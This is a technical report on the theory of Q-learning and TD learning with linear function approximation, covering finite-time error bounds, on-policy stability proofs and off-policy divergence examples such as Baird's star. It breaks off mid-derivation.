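# Q-learning with linear function approximation: finite-time guarantees and the risk of divergence

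## The Q-learning update, the equation it tries to solve, and what a finite-time bound states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions in sequence, where each action brings a reward and changes the situation for the next choice. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his 1989 dissertation, is one of its best-known algorithms. For every situation and action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. In a small problem, a table can hold a separate entry for each estimate. A large problem has too many situations for a table, and the simplest substitute is to compute each estimate as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the situation and the action, and have the algorithm learn the weights.

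The table-based version provably finds the right values, but with features the weights grow without limit on some very small problems. In 1999 Richard Sutton listed the behaviour of Q-learning with function approximation among the four most important open theoretical questions in the field (recalled in Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2022, *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*). Part of that question is still open.

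### The table-based algorithm and why it converges

The standard model is a discounted Markov decision process with a finite set of states s and a finite set of actions a. Taking action a in state s yields an expected reward R(s,a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given the state. The optimal Q-function Q⋆(s,a) is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can collect after starting in s with action a. An agent that knows Q⋆ can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q⋆(s,a) in each state.

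Q⋆ is the only solution of the Bellman equation Q = F(Q), where F is the Bellman optimality operator:

(FQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The operator F is a contraction in the maximum norm ‖·‖∞, the largest absolute entry of a vector. If two Q-functions differ by at most ε in every entry, their maxima over actions differ by at most ε in every state. Averaging over next states cannot widen this gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γε. Applying F repeatedly therefore converges to Q⋆ at a geometric rate from any starting guess.

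Some papers, including *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning* (Meyn, 2024), minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. Setting the reward to minus the cost flips the sign of Q and turns every minimum into a maximum. The rest of this report uses rewards.

A learning agent does not know P and cannot apply F. It sees single transitions: in state s it took action a, received r and arrived in s′. Table-based Q-learning uses each one to adjust one entry,

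Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where α is the step size. The expression r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is the target, and the bracket is the temporal-difference error. Because the target contains the current estimate, the method bootstraps. It is also off-policy, since the maximum refers to the greedy policy while the data come from a behaviour policy that has to explore.

Each pair (s,a) is updated with long-run frequency d(s,a), and D is the diagonal matrix of these frequencies. Chen and Maguluri (2026) show in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* that the averaged table update is a step towards DF(Q) + (I − D)Q, and that this map is again a maximum-norm contraction, with factor 1 − d_min(1 − γ), where d_min is the frequency of the rarest pair. So if every pair keeps being updated and the step sizes decay suitably, the table converges to Q⋆.

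### Linear Q-learning and its mean update

Linear Q-learning gives each state-action pair a feature vector φ(s,a) with m entries and estimates its value as φ(s,a)ᵀθ, where θ holds m weights. Stacking the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ gives Q = Φθ. The update becomes

θ ← θ + α φ(s,a) [ r + γ max φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ − φ(s,a)ᵀθ ]

Tabular Q-learning is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere. With other features, a temporal-difference error δ at (s,a) changes the estimate at another pair by αδ times the inner product of the two feature vectors. This allows the method to generalise, but it also means that an update can change its own target.

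To see where the algorithm is heading, average out the chance. Let V_θ(s) be the largest value of φ(s,a)ᵀθ over actions. The pair (s,a) arrives with frequency d(s,a), and given the pair, the target averages to R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_θ(s′). Multiplying the averaged bracket by φ(s,a) and summing over pairs gives the expected change in the weights per unit of step size, the mean update:

g(θ) = ΦᵀD ( R + γPV_θ − Φθ )

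The vector in parentheses is the Bellman error, the amount by which the current estimate fails the Bellman equation at each state-action pair. The condition g(θ) = 0 requires only that this error, weighted by D, be orthogonal to each of the m features, so the error itself need not be zero.

The same condition has a second reading. For any vector y of target values, the weighted least-squares fit with the given features is Πy, where Π = Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀD. The inverse exists if the features are linearly independent and every pair has positive frequency. Now g(θ) = 0 means ΦᵀDΦθ = ΦᵀD F(Φθ). Multiplying both sides by Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ turns this into

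Φθ = Π F(Φθ)

which is the projected Bellman equation: apply the Bellman operator, refit with the features, and the same function comes back. The steps reverse, so the two equations have exactly the same solutions, as Lee and Lim (2026) prove in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In general there may be no solution, or more than one. If the behaviour policy follows the current weights, D itself depends on θ, and the projection moves as the algorithm learns.

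An algorithm may fail to reach a solution even when one exists. Lee and Lim show this with two small cases, both with zero rewards, one action and γ = 0.9. They compare the averaged Q-learning step with projected value iteration, which applies F and refits completely at every round. In the first case, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, the single feature is 1 in state 1 and −10 in state 2, and 99 per cent of the updates fall on state 1. Projected value iteration multiplies the weight by −8.01/1.99, about −4, at every round and diverges, while the averaged Q-learning step with α = 0.1 reaches the solution θ = 0 in a single update. The second case has one state, which leads to itself and has feature 10. Projected value iteration multiplies the weight by 0.9 at every round and converges, while Q-learning with α = 0.5 multiplies it by −4 and diverges. The Q-learning multiplier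 is 1 − 10α, so Q-learning converges for any positive α below 0.2. Reducing the step size does not fix the harder counterexamples in the literature.

### Why the mean update is not a gradient

The update resembles stochastic gradient descent on the squared temporal-difference error, but it omits the derivative of the target, which also depends on θ. The standard convergence theory for gradient descent on a well-behaved loss therefore does not directly apply. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes this omission for temporal-difference (TD) learning, a related method that estimates the value of one given policy. Each step is a gradient step on a loss whose target is held fixed, and the target is then updated to use the new weights, so the loss changes after every step.

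The mean update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. A gradient has a symmetric matrix of derivatives, because the order of partial differentiation does not matter. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, point out that the mean TD update is linear with a matrix that in some cases is not symmetric, so in those cases it is not a gradient. The same is true of Q-learning. Consider a table with one action per state, where state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 leads to itself. The mean update of the first entry changes with the second entry at rate γd(1), because the target for entry 1 includes entry 2. The mean update of the second entry does not depend on the first, so the matrix of derivatives is not symmetric and g is not a gradient.

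That example is a table, and table-based Q-learning converges. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the lack of a fixed objective the root cause of divergence, which seems slightly too strong. A fixed loss would guard against divergence because small enough steps keep reducing it. Without one, an analysis has to find another quantity that keeps decreasing, and for the table the maximum-norm distance to Q⋆ is such a quantity. Murphy also gives a more formal and more precise explanation, that the contraction property may no longer hold with function approximation. F shrinks distances in the maximum norm. The projection Π never increases distances in the D-weighted Euclidean norm, but it can increase them in the maximum norm, so the combination ΠF need not shrink distances. In Lee and Lim's first case, ΠF stretches the weight fourfold.

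The dangerous combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data is usually called the deadly triad. Table-based Q-learning bootstraps from off-policy data but does not approximate. On-policy TD learning with linear features approximates and bootstraps, but learns from data generated by the policy it evaluates. Linear Q-learning has all three ingredients. The triad does not always cause divergence, since Lee and Lim's first case also has all three and Q-learning solves it in one step. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a case with the same two transitions and a discount factor of 0.99 in which the iterates move away from the correct weight, zero.

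### The parts of a finite-time bound

A finite-time bound is an explicit upper limit on the expected error after k updates. The cleanest specimen concerns any iteration that moves by noisy steps of constant size α towards the output of a contraction with solution x⋆. For independent samples and a small enough α, Chen and Maguluri prove a bound of the form

E‖x_k − x⋆‖² ≤ c₁(1 − c₂α)ᵏ + c₃α

with constants that depend on the problem. The first term is what remains of the starting point, and the iteration forgets it geometrically. The second is a noise floor. Each update injects noise with variance proportional to α², while the contraction removes old error at a rate proportional to α, and the two balance at a level proportional to α. A larger step forgets faster and settles at a higher floor.

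For table-based Q-learning, the per-update factor in the first term is 1 − d_min(1 − γ)α/2. If γ = 0.99 and the rarest pair receives one update in a thousand, the factor is 1 − 0.000005α, so halving that term takes roughly 139,000/α updates. The bound guarantees an expected error of ε after a number of samples that grows as ε⁻²(1 − γ)⁻⁵d_min⁻³, ignoring logarithmic factors. These are upper limits, so a poor constant may reflect the proof more than the algorithm. Chen and Maguluri say that their sample count does not match the known statistical lower bound.

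Decaying steps remove the error floor, but the convergence rate can depend heavily on how the steps are scaled. With step size α/(k + h), where h is a constant offset, the mean squared error falls as 1/k if α exceeds 1/c₂. Below that threshold it falls only as k to the power −c₂α. With an exponent of −0.01, for example, a tenfold reduction takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as many updates. Since c₂ is rarely known in advance, α may fall below the threshold in practice. Meyn notes a related problem in table-based Q-learning with steps 1/n, where the suitably rescaled error has infinite asymptotic variance when γ exceeds 1/2. Steps that decay more slowly, as 1/kᶻ with z between 0 and 1, give the slower rate 1/kᶻ but do not require α to exceed a threshold.

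So far, each sample was drawn independently from d. An agent moving through its environment instead produces a single trajectory, where each state depends on the one before, so the noise in an update no longer averages to zero given the past. Proofs handle this by conditioning on the history up to t steps earlier. Over those t steps the weights barely move, but the state becomes nearly independent of where it started. The t used is the mixing time t_α, the number of steps after which the distribution of the state is within α of its long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. For a finite chain that can reach every state and does not cycle with a fixed period, t_α grows only as log(1/α). In Chen and Maguluri's bound for this setting, the initial error starts to decay after t_α updates, and the error floor rises from order α to order αt_α. The floor therefore grows by only a logarithmic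 factor in 1/α, though t_α can still be very large if the environment mixes slowly. A behaviour policy that depends on the weights makes the analysis harder, because the chain's transition probabilities change while it is mixing.

With features there is one more part. A bound on the distance between θ and a solution θ⋆ of the projected Bellman equation has no need of it, but a bound on the distance to Q⋆ does. Chen and colleagues display it openly in their theorem for a modified linear Q-learning, which holds its targets fixed for a stretch of updates and clips them. Their bound on the expected maximum-norm error of the clipped estimate has a term for the rounds of target updates, γᵀ times the initial error after T rounds, then a starting-point term and a noise term for the updates within a round, and finally

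E_approx / (1 − γ)

Here E_approx is the worst maximum-norm error that arises from applying F to a representable function of bounded size, refitting and clipping. More data does not reduce this term, and at γ = 0.99 the bound multiplies it by 100. Accuracies below this level may be out of reach at any sample size, so Chen and colleagues acknowledge that "sample complexity", the number of samples needed for a given accuracy, is strictly speaking not well defined. They quote the rate ε⁻² for the part of the error that data can remove. Rates differ considerably between settings. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies a robust variant of Q-learning, which optimises against the worst transition model in a neighbourhood of the nominal one. It shows that a trajectory length of order ε⁻⁶ is sufficient, but only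 where the features support the required accuracy.

Older theorems show that θ_k converges to θ⋆ with probability one as k goes to infinity. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved such a result for linear Q-learning under a fixed behaviour policy and further conditions. This kind of result covers essentially every individual run, which a bound on the average does not. But it gives no rate, so it could hold for an algorithm that needed 10¹⁰⁰ updates to make useful progress. A finite-time bound with a constant step size limits the average error at every k, but it does not imply convergence, since the weights may keep fluctuating within the noise floor forever.

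### Four outcomes to keep apart

Papers on linear Q-learning use "stable" and "convergent" to mean several different things. The weights diverge if their size grows without bound. They stay bounded if their size remains below some finite limit for the whole run. They converge if they approach a single point. Users want the learned values to be accurate, which means that Φθ is close to Q⋆.

Q-learning with linear function approximation can diverge even when the right answer exists and the features can represent it. In Lee and Lim's one-state case, the true value is zero and θ = 0 represents it exactly, but with α = 0.5 the weight quadruples in size at every step.

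Bounded weights need not converge. In the same one-state case α = 0.2 makes the multiplier exactly −1, and the weight flips between θ and −θ for ever. This gap is a live one in the theory. Meyn proves that the weights of linear Q-learning stay bounded under a certain near-greedy behaviour policy, and lists convergence as open. Under a policy of the same kind, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, add a rate, in a bound that for steps decaying as 1/t reads

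E‖θ_t‖² ≤ B₁(t + t₀)^(−B₂α) ‖θ₀‖² + B₃

It resembles the bounds above and also has a starting-point term, but the left side measures the distance of the weights from zero, and B₃ stays constant even as the step sizes decay. The theorem shows how fast the weights enter a bounded region, but not what they do there. For the table-based algorithm, the same authors bound the distance to Q⋆ itself, and that bound goes to zero.

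The weights can converge without giving accurate values. Suppose there are two states, each with a single action that leads back to the same state, with rewards 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. The true values are 0 and 10. Both states have the same single feature, equal to 1, so they share one estimate θ. If a fraction p of the independent samples comes from the state with reward 1, the mean update is p − 0.1θ, and with suitably decaying steps the weight converges to 10p. With p = 0.5, the estimate is 5 and each state is off by 5, the best these features allow. With p = 0.99, the estimate is 9.9, which is off by only 0.1 in the state that supplies most of the data but by 9.9 in the other.

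## Why on-policy TD learning with linear features is stable

The Bellman operator is a contraction in the max norm, while the projection onto the features is non-expansive in the D-weighted norm, so their combination can increase distances. When TD learning evaluates a fixed policy from data that the same policy generates, the Bellman operator is also a contraction in the D-weighted norm, whatever the features, and TD learning converges.

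A fixed policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain on the states. TD(0), the simplest form of TD learning, gives each state a feature vector φ(s), estimates its value as φ(s)ᵀθ, and after each transition from s to s′ makes the update

θ ← θ + α φ(s) [ r + γ φ(s′)ᵀθ − φ(s)ᵀθ ]

There is no maximum over actions, because the policy has already chosen. In this section P holds the state-to-state transition probabilities under the policy, Φ has one row per state, and d(s) is the share of time that the chain spends in state s in the long run. Suppose that the chain can reach every state from every other and does not cycle with a fixed period. Then d is unique, positive everywhere and stationary, which means that one more transition leaves it unchanged:

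Σ d(s) P(s′|s) = d(s′), summing over s

The mean update is g(θ) = ΦᵀD(R + γPΦθ − Φθ). If θ⋆ makes it zero, subtracting g(θ⋆) removes the rewards and leaves

g(θ) = A(θ − θ⋆), where A = ΦᵀD(γP − I)Φ

Stability is therefore a question about the single matrix A.

### The inequality, step by step

Write ‖v‖²_D for Σ d(s)v(s)². The claim is that for every weight vector θ

θᵀΦᵀD(γP − I)Φθ ≤ −(1 − γ)‖Φθ‖²_D

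Take any vector v with one entry per state. The entry (Pv)(s) is the average of v over the states that can follow s. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so

(Pv)(s)² ≤ Σ P(s′|s) v(s′)², summing over s′

Now weight both sides by d(s) and add up over s. Collecting the terms that belong to each next state gives

‖Pv‖²_D ≤ Σ [ Σ d(s) P(s′|s) ] v(s′)²

where the inner sum runs over s and the outer one over s′. This is the point, and the only point, at which the proof uses stationarity: the bracket equals d(s′), so the right-hand side is ‖v‖²_D. Hence ‖Pv‖_D ≤ ‖v‖_D, and the transition matrix does not expand the D-weighted norm.

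Two lines finish the argument. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, vᵀDPv is at most ‖v‖_D ‖Pv‖_D, which is now at most ‖v‖²_D. Therefore

vᵀD(γP − I)v ≤ γ‖v‖²_D − ‖v‖²_D = −(1 − γ)‖v‖²_D

and setting v = Φθ gives the claim.

Applying the inequality to θ − θ⋆ gives (θ − θ⋆)ᵀg(θ) ≤ −(1 − γ)‖Φ(θ − θ⋆)‖²_D. The left side is half the rate at which the squared distance to θ⋆ changes as the weights follow the mean update. The inequality is a drift condition, meaning it ensures that the mean update shortens the distance to the solution from every starting point. The features enter only through the product Φθ, so no choice of features can reverse the sign. If the features are linearly independent, the right side is negative everywhere except at θ⋆, A is invertible, and the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution.

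Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, give the same proof in terms of random variables, which makes the role of the data easier to see. For a state drawn from d, let ξ be its value under θ⋆ minus its value under θ, and let ξ′ be the same difference at the next state in the chain. Because d is stationary, ξ and ξ′ have the same distribution, so E[ξξ′] cannot exceed E[ξ²]. Since γ < 1, the error in the target, γξ′, is on average smaller than the error ξ that the update is meant to correct.

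### A two-state chain, sampled in two ways

Let state 1 always lead to state 2, and let state 2 lead to either state with probability 1/2. Each state has a single feature, equal to 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. All rewards are zero and γ = 0.9, so the true values are zero and θ = 0 represents them exactly. The chain enters state 1 only from state 2, on half of its departures, so d(1) is half of d(2) and the stationary weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

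In state 1 the estimate is θ and the target is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ, so the update there is +0.8θ, away from the solution. In state 2 the estimate is 2θ and the target averages 0.9 × 1.5θ = 1.35θ. The temporal-difference error is −0.65θ, and multiplying by the feature gives −1.3θ. The mean update is

(1/3)(0.8θ) + (2/3)(−1.3θ) = −0.6θ

The updates at state 1, a third of the total, push the weight in the wrong direction, but every visit to state 1 leads straight to state 2, where the update brings the estimate back down.

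The inequality guarantees only half of this pull. Here ‖Φθ‖²_D = (1/3)θ² + (2/3)4θ² = 3θ², so the guaranteed mean update is −0.3θ. An exact identity that Liu and Olshevsky proved, and on which Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, build their analysis, accounts for the other half. With v = Φ(θ − θ⋆),

−(θ − θ⋆)ᵀg(θ) = (1 − γ)‖v‖²_D + γ · ½ Σ d(s)P(s′|s)(v(s′) − v(s))²

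where the sum runs over both s and s′. The extra term measures how much the value error changes from one state to the next. In the example it changes by θ on the moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 1, each of which makes up a third of all transitions. The term is 0.9 × ½ × (2/3)θ² = 0.3θ², and the total is 0.6θ².

Now keep the chain, the policy and the features, but take 90 per cent of the updates from state 1. The mean update becomes

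0.9(0.8θ) + 0.1(−1.3θ) = +0.59θ

and the mean path leads away from zero from any other starting weight, however small the steps. With these sampling weights ‖Φθ‖²_D is 1.3θ² while ‖PΦθ‖²_D is 3.825θ². The transition matrix stretches the norm by a factor of about 1.7, more than a discount factor of 0.9 can offset. The sign flips once state 1 supplies more than about 62 per cent of the updates. No long trajectory of this chain could supply that many, since the chain never stays in state 1 for two steps running and so spends at most about half its time there. The bad data have to come from somewhere else, such as a simulator that restarts in state 1 or a different policy.

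Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that for any sampling distribution over two or more states, fixed in advance without regard to the dynamics, there is a Markov chain and a feature for which TD(0) diverges under that distribution. This happens even with suitably decaying step sizes.

### What the weights converge to, and how good it is

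The positive result in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 paper is the standard convergence theorem for on-policy TD learning. It assumes a single endless trajectory of the chain, linearly independent features, and step sizes with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. If the chain is finite, these conditions are enough for the weights to converge with probability one to the unique solution of Φθ = ΠT(Φθ), where T is the Bellman operator of the fixed policy. Infinite state spaces need further conditions on how fast the chain approaches its steady state and how fast the features grow.

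The same norm argument bounds the error of the limit. Let V be the true value function of the policy, so that ΠV is the best fit the features allow. The error V − Φθ⋆ splits into V − ΠV and ΠV − Φθ⋆, which are orthogonal in the D-weighted sense. Since V = TV and Φθ⋆ = ΠTΦθ⋆, the second part is the difference between two outputs of ΠT, and its norm is at most γ‖V − Φθ⋆‖_D. Pythagoras then gives

‖V − Φθ⋆‖_D ≤ ‖V − ΠV‖_D / √(1 − γ²)

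The main theorem in the 1997 paper has the weaker factor 1/(1 − γ), and a footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with the improvement. At γ = 0.99, the weaker factor is 100 and the improved one is about 7. If the features can represent V exactly, the right side of the bound is zero and TD learning finds V.

TD learning can be stable and still converge to a rather poor estimate, as the two-state chain shows. If state 1 has a reward of 1, the true values are about 3.79 and 3.10. The features force the estimate for state 2 to be twice that for state 1, so no weight fits well. The best fit is θ = 1.80, with a D-weighted error of 1.22. The mean update is now 1/3 − 0.6θ, so TD learning converges to θ = 0.56, with an error of 2.48. That is about 2.03 times the best possible error, fairly close to the factor of 2.29 that the bound permits.

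The excess error comes from bootstrapping. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed the TD(λ) family, in which a parameter λ between 0 and 1 shifts the targets from one-step estimates towards complete observed returns. The general factor in their error bound is (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ), which falls to 1 at λ = 1, where the targets contain no estimates. They also pointed to experiments in which learning was considerably faster with smaller values of λ, so a less accurate limit can be worth accepting.

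### The first finite-time bounds

The 1997 theorem contains no rate. Bhandari and colleagues obtained rates by treating TD learning as if it were gradient descent, which it is not. Besides the drift condition they needed a limit on the size of the mean update. For feature vectors of length at most 1, they showed that ‖g(θ)‖ ≤ 2‖Φ(θ − θ⋆)‖_D. Expanding the square after one noiseless step of size α then gives

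‖θ_{t+1} − θ⋆‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ⋆‖² − (2α(1 − γ) − 4α²)‖Φ(θ_t − θ⋆)‖²_D

With α = (1 − γ)/4, the coefficient of the last term is (1 − γ)²/4, so each step makes progress in proportion to the current value error.

This inequality gives a rate in two ways. We can sum it over all steps to bound the value error of the averaged weights, which requires no further assumptions about the features. We can also use ω, the smallest eigenvalue of ΦᵀDΦ. Since ‖Φθ‖²_D ≥ ω‖θ‖², the distance itself shrinks by a constant factor at each step. This eigenvalue is close to zero when some weight vector of length 1 gives estimates close to zero in nearly all the states the chain visits often.

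Both survive noise. For transitions drawn independently from the stationary distribution and a constant step of 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, Bhandari and colleagues bound the expected squared value error of the averaged weights by

(‖θ_0 − θ⋆‖² + 2σ²) / ((1 − γ)√T)

for T at least 64/(1 − γ)². Here σ² is the mean squared length of a single update at θ⋆. Steps that decay as 1/t, with a scale set by 1/((1 − γ)ω), improve the rate to 1/T, but the constant can then grow as 1/((1 − γ)²ω²) and the user has to know ω.

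The proof is harder when the data come from a single trajectory. The mixing-time argument works only if the weights move slowly, but the size of an update grows with the size of the weights, which the proof has yet to bound. Bhandari and colleagues therefore added a projection to the algorithm: after every update, weights outside a ball of radius R are moved back to its surface. The ball has to contain θ⋆. With the projection, both rates hold again up to a logarithmic factor and a factor for the mixing time, with the noise level σ² replaced by the cruder (r_max + 2R)², where r_max is the largest reward. They described the projection "mainly as a tool that enables clean finite time analysis" and asked whether it could be removed.

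If we ignore constants and logarithms, the 1/T bound is tighter than the 1/√T bound only when T exceeds 1/((1 − γ)²ω²). For γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.001, that is ten billion updates.

Srikant and Ying (2019), in *Finite-Time Error Bounds For Linear Stochastic Approximation and TD Learning*, removed the projection for constant steps on a single trajectory. They assumed a chain that approaches its stationary distribution geometrically and a matrix A whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts. Such a matrix has a positive definite companion M that solves AᵀM + MA = −I, and the quantity (θ − θ⋆)ᵀM(θ − θ⋆) shrinks along the mean path. Over one mixing time τ the weights can move by at most about 2ατ times their own size plus a constant. For small enough ατ, the shrinkage outweighs the error due to this movement, so the proof needs no prior bound on the weights. After normalising the updates, they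 obtain for k ≥ τ

E‖θ_k − θ⋆‖² ≤ κ(1 − 0.9α/m)^(k−τ) (1.5‖θ_0 − θ⋆‖ + 0.5b)² + Cατ

where m is the largest eigenvalue of M, κ is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, and b bounds the random part of an update at θ⋆. This is the same shape as Chen and Maguluri's bound, a forgotten starting point plus a noise floor.

The theorem requires 62m(1 + b)ατ + αm ≤ 0.05. Since m is at least 1/2 after normalisation, ατ must stay below about 0.0016 even in the best case. Users rarely know m, so they cannot tell whether a given step size qualifies. Srikant and Ying also found that, with a constant step size, sufficiently high moments of the error can be infinite in the long run, so rare large errors can occur even when the mean-square error is bounded.

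### What work since 2025 has added

The 1/√T rate was not proved without a projection until 2025. Earlier proofs without one all relied on a contraction, so their constants got worse as ω approached zero. Lee and Orabona bounded the weights without relying on ω. The drift term is never positive, so only the noise can make the weights grow. At each step, the noise contributes an amount proportional to the squared step size times the squared size of the weights. Steps of 1/√t are slightly too large because their squares sum to infinity. Dividing the steps by logarithmic factors makes this sum small enough to show by induction that the weights stay within a certain radius in expectation. The proof did not need the additional regularity conditions that Bhandari and colleagues had expected removing the projection to require.

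The theorem applies only when the number of updates T satisfies ln T ≥ 2/ln³(1/ρ), where ρ is the factor by which the chain's distance from stationarity shrinks per step. This requires about 400 updates for ρ = 0.5, but more than 10⁷⁰⁰ for ρ = 0.9, which is still a fast-mixing chain.

A successor paper, *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)* (Lee and Orabona, 2026), instead puts the mixing time τ into the step size, which is proportional to 1/(τ log(t)√t). The bound on the averaged weights now holds with high probability, not just in expectation. Up to logarithms, it is the smaller of τ/√T and τ²/((1 − γ)ωT), so one schedule achieves the better rate without requiring ω. The schedule does require τ, which is not usually known either.

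Chandak and Borkar (2025) prove a stronger kind of high-probability result in *A Concentration Bound for TD(0) with Function Approximation*. They bound the error at all times after some n₀ simultaneously, on one trajectory and without projection. The paper corrects an earlier one that applied to TD(0) a theorem that requires bounded weights, although nobody had proved that the weights were bounded. The new proof instead allows for a small probability that the weights grow large. The constants in the bound depend on the contraction factor, and part of the bound stays fixed over time.

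Almost all of this work assumes linearly independent features. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption without changing the algorithm. If two features are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the estimates, so a whole line of weight vectors solves the projected equation. All the solutions give the same values, so the natural measure of error is the distance from the weights to the solution set. For a single trajectory and step sizes α/(t + t₀) with large enough constants, the expected squared distance falls as log(t)/t. Redundant features do no harm because the drift inequality controls Φθ and does not require independence.

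Negative definiteness of A, which the inequality guarantees, is also more than convergence requires. It makes the Euclidean distance to θ⋆ shrink at every moment along the mean path. If the eigenvalues of A merely have negative real parts, the distance may grow for a while before it shrinks. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025) proved in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* that this weaker property is enough for linear updates on a single trajectory to stay bounded with probability one and to converge. Their result again needs no projection, but it gives no rate. So if the inequality fails, divergence is possible but not proven. The two-state chain has only one weight, so the two properties coincide there and +0.59 does mean that the mean path diverges.

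### Two properties that Q-learning loses

On-policy TD learning takes its data from the policy it evaluates, whereas linear Q-learning is off-policy. Let P_θ be the matrix of transitions between state-action pairs when the greedy policy picks the next action. For Q-learning, the proof would need dᵀP_θ = dᵀ, which is false in general. P_θ can then increase a vector's D-weighted norm, as P did when state 1 supplied 90 per cent of the updates.

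The TD update is also linear in the weights, so one matrix A describes the mean update for all weights, and a single inequality on A is enough to prove stability. The maximum over actions makes the Q-learning update only piecewise linear. P_θ changes whenever the weights cross a boundary where a different action becomes greedy, so g(θ) − g(θ⋆) is no longer a fixed matrix times θ − θ⋆. If the agent acted greedily on its current estimates, the data would be closer to the target policy, but the sampling distribution would then change with the weights as well. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy explicitly excluded this case from their theorem.

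## How off-policy bootstrapping makes the weights grow without bound

Off-policy data can make the weights diverge even without the maximum over actions. With a fixed target policy, the mean update is linear in the weights, as in the on-policy case, and only the sampling distribution differs.

### Two states and one weight

The smallest standard example changes one transition in the two-state chain above. State 1 still leads to state 2, but state 2 now always leads back to itself. The features are again 1 and 2 and all rewards are zero, so θ = 0 still gives the exact values. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) build their intuition on this example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* and credit it to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

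In state 1 the estimate is θ and the target is 2γθ, so an update there moves the weight by (2γ − 1)θ per unit of step size. In state 2 the estimate is 2θ and the target is again 2γθ. The error is −2(1 − γ)θ, and multiplying by the feature gives −4(1 − γ)θ. If the two states receive shares d₁ and d₂ of the updates, the mean update is

g(θ) = [ d₁(2γ − 1) − 4d₂(1 − γ) ] θ

At γ = 0.9 the bracket is 0.8d₁ − 0.4d₂, so the weight diverges when d₁ exceeds 1/3. In state 1, raising θ by 1 raises the estimate by 1 and the target by 1.8, so each update widens the gap between them. In state 2 each update narrows the gap, but slowly, because the target is always 0.9 times the estimate.

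If each state receives half of the updates, the mean update is 0.2θ, and with α = 0.1 the expected weight grows by 2 per cent a step. After 1,000 steps it is about 4 × 10⁸ times its starting value. A run that visits each state exactly 500 times grows by a factor of only about 7 × 10⁷, because runs that visit state 1 more often raise the average. The rewards and transitions have no noise and the features are adequate, so neither noise nor poor features cause the growth. A smaller step size only slows it. Even with steps that decay as 1/k, the expected weight grows roughly as k to the power 0.2.

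A discount factor closer to 1 makes the problem worse. For γ above 1/2, the weight diverges whenever d₁, the share of data from state 1, exceeds 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), which is just under 4 per cent at γ = 0.99. For γ of 1/2 or less, no sampling distribution makes this example diverge. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) uses γ = 0.99 with 99 per cent of the data from state 1. The mean update is then about 0.97θ, and with α = 0.1 the weight doubles every seven or eight updates.

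### Baird's star

In 1995 Leemon Baird published a larger example, which became a standard test for off-policy methods. His original had six states, but this section describes the seven-state version from Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, which is probably the one most readers will see.

Six outer states surround a central one, state 7. Each state offers two actions, called solid and dashed. The solid action always leads to state 7, and the dashed action leads to one of the six outer states with equal probability. All rewards are zero and γ = 0.99. There are eight weights. The value estimate is 2w_i + w₈ for outer state i and w₇ + 2w₈ for state 7, so all seven states share w₈, and each other weight affects only one state's estimate. The true values are all zero, and setting every weight to zero represents them.

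The behaviour policy takes the solid action with probability 1/7 and the dashed one with probability 6/7. The next state is therefore equally likely to be any of the seven, regardless of the current state, and each state makes up a seventh of the data. The target policy always takes the solid action, so it would go to state 7 on the first step and stay there.

The example is usually stated for policy evaluation, where TD(0) estimates the value of the target policy. Because the data come from a different behaviour policy, TD(0) multiplies each update by the importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The ratio is 7 for the solid action and 0 for the dashed one. On average, this is the same as updating every state equally often towards γ times the estimate for state 7. The ratio corrects the expected target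 of each state's update but does not change how often each state is visited.

Because the outer states play identical roles, differences between their estimates die out, and two numbers describe what is left: x, the common estimate for the outer states, and y, the estimate for state 7. An outer state has error γy − x. State 7 has error −(1 − γ)y. Each outer update moves its own weight by twice the error and w₈ by the error itself. Six such updates together therefore raise x by 4 + 6 = 10 times the error and y by 12 times the error. Adding the effect of the update at state 7, the mean changes per unit of step size are

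x: (1/7) [ 10(γy − x) − 2(1 − γ)y ]

y: (1/7) [ 12(γy − x) − 5(1 − γ)y ]

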